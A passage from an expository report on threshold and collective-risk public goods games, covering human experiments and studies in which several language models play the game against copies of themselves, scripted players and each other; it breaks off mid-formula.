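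Players in large groups didn't invest significantly less per person, so chance may explain part of those groups' lower success rate. If people give slightly less than their fair share on average, a group of three can still succeed because one member happens to be generous, while in a group of eleven high and low contributions tend to cancel out. Suppose each player's total averages 18 against a fair share of 20, with a standard deviation of 5, and players decide independently. A group of three would then reach its target about 24% of the time and a group of eleven about 9% of the time, even though players in both behave the same way. Real players react to each other, so this can't be the full explanation. Still, a lower success rate in larger groups is weak evidence that their members are less willing to give.

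### When everyone's effort is needed

In the *weakest-link* game, the lowest contribution in the group determines what everyone gets. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) first tested it in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7. In Weber's (2006) version, from *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player earns 20 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents times their own choice. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1, but someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses 30 cents.

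The game is a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two, so doubt about the other players can be enough to make the group fail. If the others will each pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 is better than picking 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them pick 7. A player with one partner therefore needs to be at least 50% sure that the partner will pick 7, while a player with 14 others who decide independently needs to be about 95% sure of each one.

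Weber collected the results of several such experiments after five rounds of play.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The fall from two players to three is already steep. These figures apply fairly directly to threshold games that require everyone to contribute and offer no refund. They shouldn't be used to forecast results in most other threshold games, which can still succeed when a few players hold back.

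Weber asked how large firms can exist if large groups can't coordinate, and tried building a large group up from a small one. Two students played first, and others joined on a schedule known to everyone, until all 12 were playing. When newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. None of the five groups that started with 12 members did this, and neither did any group that started with two but whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results. Evidently, starting small isn't enough, because the newcomers also have to know that the group has been succeeding, and the older members have to know that the newcomers know this.

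### Deciding who will contribute

Communication has helped in most of these experiments, though for different reasons. It can settle who contributes, make players more confident that others will contribute, or make them feel bound to do what they said they would.

One of the oldest experiments gives the clearest example of groups settling who contributes. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) offered small groups a good that required a fixed number of contributors, each paying a fixed amount. Groups that could talk worked out how many contributors they needed and chose who they would be. They always got the good and almost never had more contributors than they needed. Groups that couldn't talk fell short 35% of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones had too many contributors, so fewer than a third of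 these groups had exactly the number they needed.

Naming the contributors works because each of them then knows they are pivotal. In the five-player game with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 10, suppose the group names three people and the other two stay out. Each named player should contribute if there is at least a 30% chance that both of the other named players will, which works out to about a 55% chance for each.

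Some risk remains because nothing forces the named players to pay. Van de Kragt and colleagues argue that each can expect reasonable behaviour from people in the same position, but they accept that a larger group is more likely to include someone unreasonable. At the same prices, a player in a named set of ten would have to believe that each of the other nine was about 87% likely to pay.

Players had identical costs in that example, so it didn't matter to the group's total who paid. When costs differ, the group does best if the people with the lowest costs contribute, but if each player knows only their own cost, anyone can exaggerate it to get out of paying. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, studied a related case in which players had private information about their endowments and two of three had to contribute. Before deciding,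 players could send one of two messages. Players attended closely to the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent, and the overall results were mixed.

In *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017) returned to groups of three with a threshold of two, this time with private costs. They compared binary messages, a larger set of numerical messages and free text chat, and calculated the largest gain theoretically possible with each. Only chat produced significant gains, which reached the theoretical limit.

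One likely reason is that a single round of yes/no messages doesn't always settle who should contribute. If exactly two of the three players say yes, they know to contribute. If all three say yes, one of them should hold back, but they have no way to agree on which one. In a chat, one of them can offer. However, three people with a threshold of two is about the easiest version of this problem, and it isn't clear that chat would work as well for a group of thirty.

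### Keeping up confidence

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, players could only send messages about such things as whether they expected to reach the target, whether they were satisfied with how things were going, and whether others should do more. Players couldn't use the messages to assign roles, but success rates still roughly doubled.

Messages mainly changed how groups responded to falling behind. Most of the larger groups were well short of schedule after five rounds, with or without messages. Without messages, the groups that eventually failed gave up, and finished further below the target than nearly all failing groups would have if their members had invested at random. With messages, players kept investing, and the groups that failed usually missed the target by a little. The players who kept investing were those who had been giving at least their fair share, while those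 who mostly gave nothing seemed unaffected.

This hurt the groups that still failed, because they contributed almost enough to reach the threshold and then faced the same 50% chance of losing the rest of their money. It happened to most groups of 11 even when they could send messages. Communication that encourages people to contribute without making success likely can leave them worse off than no communication, at least when there's no refund.

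A proposal is more specific than a statement of mood. *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?* (Feltovich and Grossman, 2015) studied a one-shot threshold game with groups of 2 to 15. Every member chose a suggestion of the form "Everyone should choose X", and one of these, picked at random, was broadcast. One such message can reach a group of any size, but each listener still has to believe that enough others will follow it. Because the suggestion is the same for everyone, it also can't designate three contributors in a group of five. It therefore suits games that need nearly everyone to contribute better than games that need only some members to.

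### Rich players, poor players and pledges

The fair share is an obvious target when players start with equal amounts, but players who start with different amounts may disagree about what is fair. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tested this with pairs of students who played 20 rounds without talking. Each pair had 48 tokens a round and had to contribute 24 of them for each player to earn 20. In some pairs, each player had 24 tokens. In others, one player had 36 and the other had 12.

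Unequal pairs could justify at least three ways of splitting the contribution. If both players gave 12 tokens, the poorer player would give up everything and end with 20 tokens, while the richer player would end with 44. If both gave half of what they had, they would end with 26 and 38. If the richer player gave the whole 24, both would end with 32. Giving half was the most common choice, but unequal pairs still succeeded less often than equal ones, especially in the first few rounds, when their combined contributions were often too high or too low. In groups of four, the disadvantage of unequal groups lasted through all 20 rounds. A difference in how much each player's tokens counted toward the threshold did not by itself reduce success.

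Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, asked whether pledges could help with this. They used the collective-risk game of Milinski and colleagues, with 240 students in groups of six. Each player had €40, the group had to invest €120 over ten rounds, and a group that fell short had a 50% chance of losing whatever its members had kept. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In equal groups it invested €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups it invested €4 a round for each of three "poor" players, leaving them with €28 each, and nothing for three "rich" players, who still had €40 each. Both kinds of group had invested €36 by the time players began making their own choices.

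From there, an equal split would cost each player another €14. The rich would then end with €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody invested any more. The poor would end with €14 either way, so they had no financial reason to help unless the rich paid more than half of what remained.

In half of the groups, players could make non-binding announcements of what they planned to invest, once before they started making their own choices and again after round 7.

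| | Successes without pledges | Successes with pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each cell, even the rise from two successes to six could be chance. The experiment by Wang, Jusup and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

People largely kept their pledges. After the second pledge, unequal groups promised an average of €32.6 for the last three rounds and paid €31.8, and equal groups promised €29.6 and paid €30. The experiment can't show whether pledging made them feel obliged, because a player who simply announces an existing plan and sticks to it will also seem to keep a promise, and the others can use pledges to judge whether the target is still within reach. Tavoni and colleagues also found that players who stuck closer to their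 pledges were more often in successful groups, though that is partly arithmetic, since a group whose members pay less than they promised is more likely to miss the target.

Unequal groups tended to succeed when the rich contributed generously early on. In the first round they controlled, rich players invested an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end of a successful game, rich and poor had each invested about €20, including the forced rounds. Some groups managed this without any pledges. In failed groups, the rich had invested €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Afterwards, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

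### Voting on a minimum

An agreement can also set a common standard. *Collective agreements and social norms in impure public goods provision* (Nainggolan, Oude Lansink and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 141 Greek and Italian farmers and foresters in groups of 8 to 12. Each had 50 tons of plant material to divide between a safe buyer and a "biorefinery". If the group sent less than 30% of its material to the biorefinery (an average of 15 tons per person), those who had sent any lost money on it.

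After five ordinary rounds, some groups began voting each round on a minimum contribution, and the median vote became a non-binding agreement. Other groups heard that the biorefinery's owner suggested 15 tons each. The software reminded anyone who entered less than the minimum, but let them go ahead.

Groups that voted chose about 26 tons on average, and their contributions rose from 29.8 tons to 33.2. In groups that got the suggestion, contributions hardly changed, from 29.9 tons to 30.6. In both kinds of group, fewer people gave under 15 tons.

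Voting on a minimum contribution appeared to work better than having the owner suggest one, but the voted minimum was also much higher. The owner's suggestion was about half of what people were already giving, so it could do little to raise the average. Nainggolan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to impose the higher minimum from outside to learn whether the vote itself mattered. The difference between the two treatments was also not significant in one test and only marginally significant in a regression with control variables.

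A larger problem with applying this result to groups that struggle to reach a threshold is that these groups were already giving about twice the threshold on average before anyone voted. Free riding was also less tempting than usual. Once the threshold was met, a ton sent to the biorefinery earned its owner €150 on average, compared with €100 from the safe buyer, though with a 50% chance of a loss. The experiment is better evidence that an agreed minimum can raise contributions that are already adequate than that it can help a failing group reach the threshold.

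### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All of these remedies rely on players knowing how much the group needs to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a game in which players could avert a shared disaster by contributing enough. When players knew the threshold, they nearly always averted the disaster. Uncertainty about how much damage it would do made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

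A simplified example shows why. Six players will each lose €30 unless their contributions reach a threshold. If they know the threshold is €120, and each expects the others to pay their €20 share, then each player's own share decides whether the group reaches it, so each would rather pay €20 than lose €30. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €90 and €150. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of the loss by one-sixtieth, which is worth 50 cents to the player who pays it and €3 to the whole group. The threshold game now resembles the linear game, in which every player does best by giving nothing.

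If the range is only €10 wide, from €115 to €125, each euro is worth €3 to the player who pays it, and the group can agree to pay €125 to be safe. With these numbers, the incentive to contribute disappears once the range is more than €30 wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind, tested uncertainty on both sides of it, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Narrowing the uncertainty may therefore have no effect on contributions until the range nears the dividing line, where a little more narrowing may raise them sharply.

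Pledges are much less useful when players don't know the threshold. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, each of six players proposes a total for the group and pledges an amount of their own before rounds 1 and 6. In experiments that collect both proposals and pledges, the two closely match what players pay when the threshold is known. When it isn't, players pledge less than their own proposals would require, and then pay less than they pledged. Groups do even worse if they don't know how likely each possible threshold is, although members who show early on that they will pay their share can still help.

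## Six copies of one model facing a shared loss

The simplest way to test language models in a threshold game is to use the same model for every player. The players then have equal money, know the threshold and read nearly identical prompts, so much of what divides groups of people is missing. Huynh and colleagues ran 550 collective-risk games of this kind with five models, varying the probability of the shared loss from zero to certainty. About three-quarters of the groups reached the target, but most of the models contributed about the same amount whether or not the target was worth reaching.

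### When the target is worth reaching

The rules come from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the game with human players. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The group needs 120 units by the end, so the fair share is 20 per player, or 2 per round. If the group falls short, there is a probability p that all its members lose everything they kept.

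If each player pays 20, each ends with 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p and otherwise ends with nothing, for an average of 40 × (1 − p). The average payoffs are equal when p is 1/2.

| Probability of the loss (p) | Average payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if everyone pays 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 |

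Paying more than 120 wastes the excess, and paying more than 0 but less than 120 wastes the whole amount. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore pay nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2.

The equilibria change at the same point, p = 1/2. Nobody paying is an equilibrium at any p below 1, because one player can add at most 40 units and the group needs 120. For a total of exactly 120 to be an equilibrium, no player can be better off paying nothing. A player who pays x keeps 40 − x, but would get 40 × (1 − p) on average by paying nothing and letting the group fail, so x can be at most 40p. Six players can therefore raise at most 240p, which reaches 120 only if p is at least 1/2. Huynh and colleagues proved that the equilibrium totals stay the same when players can react to one another over ten rounds, as long as they don't randomise.

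When p is below 1/2, there is no dilemma, since paying nothing is best both for each player and for the group. Above 1/2, it is an ordinary threshold game with one bad equilibrium and many good ones. At p = 0.9, for example, a player would rather pay up to 36 units than let the group fail, so even very uneven splits can be equilibria.

In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, half of the groups reached the target when p was 0.9 and none did when it was 0.1. The direction fits the calculation, but the rates are imprecise because there were only ten groups at each risk level. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. In later versions of the game, *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* reports that more than 65% of 12 groups succeeded when they knew which round would be the last, and the control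 groups in *Cooperative climate action under background risk* contributed an average of 121.88 units toward a target of 120. The human results are a better guide to whether players respond to risk than to how often groups succeed.

### Nearly the same contribution at any risk

Huynh and colleagues chose one model from each of five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning. They wanted models that a company might run in large numbers. Each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

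In the table, "payoff lost" is the share of the best possible average payoff that the players missed out on, over all eleven risk levels.

| Model | Average paid per player at p = 0 | Range of averages from p = 0.1 to 1 | Games that reached 120 | Payoff lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6–21.6 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7–20.1 | 70% | 25% |
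| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0–18.9 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6–39.9 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok 4.20 contributed close to the fair share at every positive risk level. Their average contributions changed by at most 0.2 units between the lower and higher risks, whereas the best play would change by 20.

The contributions at p = 0 are harder to justify. With no risk of a loss, contributing makes the player poorer and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity is a reason to do it. Yet all 240 players running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed something in the zero-risk games. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing in those games, so it did distinguish no risk from some risk, but it contributed as much when the chance of loss was 10% as when it was 90%.

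If a group always split the cost equally, each player would end with 20 units at every risk level, 21% less than the average of 25.5 for the best play. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played almost exactly this way. A group that never contributed would also average 20 units per player across the eleven risk levels. Qwen3-235B's players averaged only 10.9 units and Grok 4.20's only 5.0, so both models would have earned far more by never contributing.

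Success rates don't show most of this. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept half of their money and Grok's kept about an eighth. GPT-5.6 Luna's 70% success rate includes the ten zero-risk games, in which missing the target was the right result. It succeeded in 77 of the 100 games with positive risk.

### Three ways to lose money

Most of the money that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna lost went towards a target that wasn't worth reaching. At p = 0.1, each player paid about 20 units to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 40, an average loss of only 4. When p was above 1/2, paying to reach the target served them well. Gemini's players made the ideal contribution in nearly every game in that range, so testing it only at p = 0.9 would not have revealed the problem.

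Groups of Grok 4.20 players contributed more than they needed to. They reached the 120-unit target after 6.7 rounds on average, and each player then contributed about 13 more units. At p = 0.8, players kept an average of 1.2 units each, when they could have expected to keep 8 if nobody had contributed.

The prompt did not display the running total, so Grok 4.20 may sometimes have failed to notice that the group had reached the target. A model could work out the total from the history, though, and Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have done so. In the last round, 89% of its players contributed nothing if the pool had already reached 120, compared with 12% if it hadn't. Miscounting also can't explain why Grok 4.20 contributed 37.4 units at zero risk, where the total made no difference.

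Qwen3-235B players usually stopped contributing one round too early. They put in 2 units almost every time for nine rounds, bringing the pool to 108, but 95% of them contributed nothing in the tenth. Only 2 of the 110 groups reached the target, and all of them would have if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution. At p = 0.9, stopping saved each player 2 units but left them with about 2 on average, instead of 20.

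If the other five are going to stop at 108, the sixth player can't rescue the group and may as well stop too. But Qwen3-235B seems to have responded to the round number rather than the state of the pool. Across all its games with the standard prompt, it skipped the last payment 93% of the time both when the group needed that payment and when the others could finish without it. Stopping in the last round makes sense in a repeated linear game, since nobody can retaliate afterwards, but in this game the last round decides whether all the earlier payments were worth making.

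GPT-5.6 Luna also missed the target in the last round, but for a different reason. Its players skipped the final payment 2% of the time when the group needed all six to pay, but 53% of the time when the other five could reach the target on their own. Skipping makes sense for one player in that position, but six copies of a model can all decide to do it at once. As a result, its groups did worse when they entered the last round with more units. They succeeded in 92% of the 99 games in which they had exactly 108 units, but in 27% of the 26 games in which they had between 110 and 118.

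A group with 110 units can still reach the threshold if one player skips. If each of the six players independently skips 53% of the time and otherwise pays 2, the chance that at most one skips is only about 8%. Identical agents would face the same difficulty in the earlier five-player game.

All 121 groups that missed the target at a positive risk were on or ahead of schedule after nine rounds, so anyone monitoring the models' contributions would have had no warning before the last round. Most of the larger groups of students in Kunming had fallen behind by the halfway point, which gave them time to notice and respond. The models' late shortfall also makes it easy for one player to cause a group to fail. When Huynh and colleagues mixed models, a single Qwen3-235B player was often enough to do this in a group whose other members contributed exactly their fair share.

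### Changing the prompt

The standard prompt contains several phrases that might push a model toward contributing. The pool is a "climate account", the loss is a "disaster", and contributions "must" reach the target. The equal split appears twice, once as an average of 2 per player per round and once in an example of what a player would have left. The prompt does not give the model a goal.

Huynh and colleagues first deleted both mentions of the equal split. No model paid significantly less, and two paid much more. Qwen3-235B's average payment rose from about 18 units to about 35, and nearly every Grok 4.20 player gave away everything. All 30 Qwen3-235B groups reached the target, compared with none in 30 matching games that mentioned the split, but their players' expected payoff fell from 10.8 units to 5.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely changed, with 97% of its players still paying exactly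 2 in every round. GPT-5.6 Luna paid the same on average, but the share of its players making the exact split fell from 83% to 56%.

Next, they replaced the climate language and the word "must" with neutral terms. In a further version, they kept the neutral terms and told the model in an opening paragraph that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average paid per player.

| Model | Standard prompt, p = 0 | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.1 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.9 |
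| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording changed payments at zero risk very little, so the moral tone of the standard prompt was not the main reason for them. Stating the goal stopped nearly all of these payments by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and most of those by Qwen3-235B. But Claude and Gemini still paid the fair share when there was any risk, even at p = 0.1.

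Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk. At p = 0.1, none of its ten groups reached the target, which left players with an expected payoff of about 29 units instead of the 20 or so they would have kept by reaching it. Stating the goal had a worse effect on Qwen3-235B at high risk. Its players paid about half of the fair share at p = 0.9, so they gave up a quarter of their money and still risked the loss.

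The goal paragraph both gave the model an aim and made that aim selfish. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing and never asked the players to maximise the group's total. Paying at zero risk doesn't help the group either, so a group goal would have shown whether any clear aim is enough to stop the players from paying.

They also wrote two paraphrases of the standard prompt that kept every rule and both mentions of the equal split. One of them reduced Grok 4.20's average from 35.1 to 20.6, which removed nearly all of its overpayment, but neither moved the other four models' averages by more than 1 unit. Across all the prompts, the share of Qwen3-235B players who dropped out in the last round ranged from 41% to 100%. The tendency to pay about the fair share is therefore better established than the two most expensive mistakes, which may partly depend on the exact wording.

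With only ten games per condition, chance can also produce false patterns. In the main run, Grok 4.20's players contributed 6.2 units more at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.1, which looks like a response to risk. When the researchers reran the same prompt, the difference was 1.9 units.

### Correct answers and unchanged play

The models might have paid at low risk because they couldn't do the calculation. To check, Huynh and colleagues ran 150 further games at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and questioned one player in each. They asked the questions in rounds 1, 5 and 10, using separate calls, and kept the answers out of the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, but the prompt contained the correct answers to those questions.

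A harder question was which of two strategies gives more cash on average: paying 2 in every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. All three changed their answers when the risk changed, but the same players paid an average of 20.1 units at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9.

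Qwen3-235B answered all 90 times that paying nothing was better, which is wrong at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The same players still paid 18 units in every game, so their moves did not follow from their answers at any of the three risk levels.

The question is easier than the game because it lays out two outcomes and asks the model to compare them. In the game, a player controls only its own payments and has to think of the comparison itself. But the numbers are the same for a player who expects the other five to pay their shares. Paying 20 leaves it with 20 for certain, and paying nothing leaves it with 40 unless the loss occurs. Three of the models could evidently compare these options when asked, but when choosing a move they either didn't compare them or didn't base their choice on the comparison.

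### Why the models might keep paying

One possible explanation is that the equal split is a focal point, which fits how precisely some of the models paid. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite found the split even without the hint, and finding it only requires dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds. But a focal point can explain only how much a player pays toward a target, not why the player would consider the target worth paying for, so it can't account for the zero-risk payments by itself. It also doesn't fit Grok 4.20's play with the standard prompt.

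Another is risk aversion, since a cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. The player would have to be very cautious, though, valuing 40 units at most 11% more than 20. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this takes a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, where 0 means caring only about the average payoff. A player with a coefficient of 1 or more would give up half of their money to avoid even a tiny chance of ending with nothing.

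Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to varying degrees. The strength of a model's preference also changed with the order of the options and when a clearly worse option was added. Buchanan and Foster's measure can't be converted directly into the coefficient needed here.

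Results with simple gambles suggest that caution this strong is unusual. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that most models took the sure option when a gamble had the same average payoff, but otherwise mostly chose the option with the higher average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the averages less closely than most, but still took the gamble in 83.5% of the trials where the gamble had the higher average. In the collective-risk game at p = 0.1, paying nothing leaves a player with 36 on average, compared with a certain 20 for paying, so a model that chose this way would seldom pay. However, the gamble experiments used different models and amounts, and one of the models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, rarely gambled even when the gamble had the higher average.

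Risk aversion clearly doesn't explain play at zero risk with the standard prompt. It also fits GPT-5.6 Luna poorly, since that model paid little at p = 0.1 once it had a stated goal. It could still explain the behavior of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid almost nothing at zero risk and the full fair share at p = 0.1 when told that only their own payoff mattered. A very cautious player would do the same, and could also answer the question about averages correctly. Testing these two models at risks of 1% or 0.1% would help, because caution alone would hardly explain paying half of their money to avoid such small risks.

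A third possible explanation is training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to be helpful and well behaved, which might teach it to contribute its share unless told otherwise. That would explain why three of the four models that contributed at zero risk mostly stopped when they were told to care only about their own payoff. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by running the game on the same model before and after this further training. Huynh and colleagues present all of these explanations as hypotheses.

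The explanations can also be combined. A trained habit of contributing could determine whether a model pays, and the focal point could determine how much. For the three models that paid the fair share most reliably, this seems to fit better than either explanation alone, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Luna's restraint at zero risk.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to more capable models. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran 41 open-weight models through six group games, including a ten-player collective-risk game. Larger models played slightly closer to what was best for the group. On a scale from 0 for the group's best outcome to 1 for the selfish equilibrium, a model ten times larger was about 0.06 closer to 0. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the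 235 billion of Qwen3-235B, whose groups almost never reached the target with the standard prompt. Kumar and colleagues also used only one risk level, p = 0.5, so they couldn't measure whether larger models adjust better to the risk.

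## Groups that mix models, or people and machines

Self-play shows how a model behaves among copies of itself, but an agent working for one user will often meet agents that behave differently. Huynh and colleagues tested mixed groups with the same game and the same five language models. They first put one model in a group with five scripted players, then put two different models in the same group.

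### One model and five scripted players

The scripted players followed one of four rules: pay 0 every round, pay 2 every round, pay 4 every round, or copy the group by paying the allowed amount nearest to the others' average in the previous round. Copiers started at 2 and kept paying 2, because one model's payment could only move that average to 1.6 or 2.4.

If the other five never pay, the group can't reach 120, because one player has only 40 units. If they always pay 4, they reach the target by themselves after six rounds. In both cases the model should pay nothing. If they always pay 2, they raise 100 units, and the group reaches the target only if the model pays the remaining 20. It should do so when the risk of loss is above 1/2 and pay nothing when it is below.

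The models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, all among the 300 in which paying the fair share of 20 was a best response. In the other 700, the only best response was to pay nothing, and no model did. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played optimally in all 60 of its games where 20 was a best response, but it would have achieved the same result by always paying the fair share.

This score is a little harsh, because the models didn't know that their partners were scripted. Paying for a few rounds to keep the target within reach is reasonable when the others might still join in. Paying after the outcome can no longer change is harder to justify. The table gives the average units paid per game.

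| Model | Total paid, partners always pay 0 | Total paid, partners always pay 4 | Paid after success became impossible (partners pay 0) | Paid after the group reached 120 (partners pay 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
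| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models almost completely stopped paying once their payments could no longer make a difference, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying. Losing track of the total could explain this when the other players always paid 4, but it is an unlikely explanation when nobody else had paid anything. Qwen3-235B even paid more with partners who gave nothing (about 30 units) than with partners who gave their fair share (about 18).

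Grok 4.20's spending depended mostly on its first move, which it made before it saw what its partners did. In the 103 of its 200 games where it opened with 4 units, it went on to contribute 38 on average, compared with 23 when it opened with 2.

The other four models adjusted to their partners in simple ways but hardly adjusted to the risk of loss. The partners' fixed payment explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what each of these models paid, while the risk explained at most 5%, including any effect it had only with certain partners. The risk would have explained half of the variation for a player who always chose the best response.

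### No room for one short payment

Six players who each contribute their fair share of 20 reach the target of 120 exactly. Qwen3-235B usually contributes 18 because it skips the last round, so a group made up of it and five players who each contribute exactly 20 usually raises 118 and misses the target.

Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of models in every possible split of the six seats, for 1,500 games in all. The groups reached the target in 1,115 of them. The table shows the successes for groups that included Qwen3-235B, with self-play for comparison.

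| Model | Six players of this model | Five, plus one Qwen3-235B | One, plus five Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never failed in self-play, but five Gemini players succeeded in only 11 of 30 games when the sixth player was Qwen3-235B. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. Its players contributed about 21 units each in self-play, one more than an equal share. The extra unit seems slightly wasteful there, but it means five Haiku players raise about 105 units and need only 15 from the sixth player.

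Among the mixed groups, 323 that included Qwen3-235B missed the target. If the Qwen3-235B players had paid 2 instead of 0 in the last round and nobody else had changed anything, 298 of these groups would have succeeded. Huynh and colleagues calculated this from the recorded moves, not from a new experiment, but it leaves little doubt that in most of these groups the shortfall came from Qwen3-235B's last-round payments.

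A margin doesn't help every group, though. Five GPT-5.6 Luna players with one Claude Haiku 4.5 player succeeded in only 16 of 30 games, a lower rate than either model had in self-play. This is probably because GPT-5.6 Luna tends to skip the last payment when the others could finish without it. One player who pays a little extra puts all five GPT-5.6 Luna players in that situation.

### One generous player, and what the others do about it

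A single Grok 4.20 player can make the difference in a group that would otherwise fail. Five Qwen3-235B players who pay 18 each raise 90, so the sixth player has to pay 30 for the group to reach the target, which is more than any of the other models usually pays. With Grok 4.20 as the sixth player, the group succeeded in 25 of 30 games.

Most models contributed less when Grok 4.20 was in the group, and the more Grok 4.20 players there were, the less they contributed. In a group with five Grok 4.20 players, a single Claude Haiku 4.5 player contributed 16.1 units, a single Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player 14.6 and a single GPT-5.6 Luna player 10.5. These three models each contributed about 19 to 21 units when grouped with five players of any other model. Only Qwen3-235B didn't reduce its contributions when grouped with Grok 4.20.

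For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, around nine-tenths of the reduction in contributions came after the group had reached the target of 120. They contributed their share until then and stopped, which did the group no harm. GPT-5.6 Luna made about two-thirds of its reduction while the group was still short of the target, which is closer to free riding and was also risky. When one Grok 4.20 player joined five GPT-5.6 Luna players, the group succeeded in 23 of 30 games, about the same rate as GPT-5.6 Luna alone.

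All these games used the standard prompt and put each model's players in one block of neighbouring positions, so the exact rates may differ with other positions or prompts. The difference between 60 of 60 and 11 of 30 is too large to be due to chance.

### Why the smaller contributor always earns more

Suppose two players in the same group pay x and y in total. The difference between the first player's average payoff and the second's is:

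- if the group reaches the target, (40 − x) − (40 − y) = y − x
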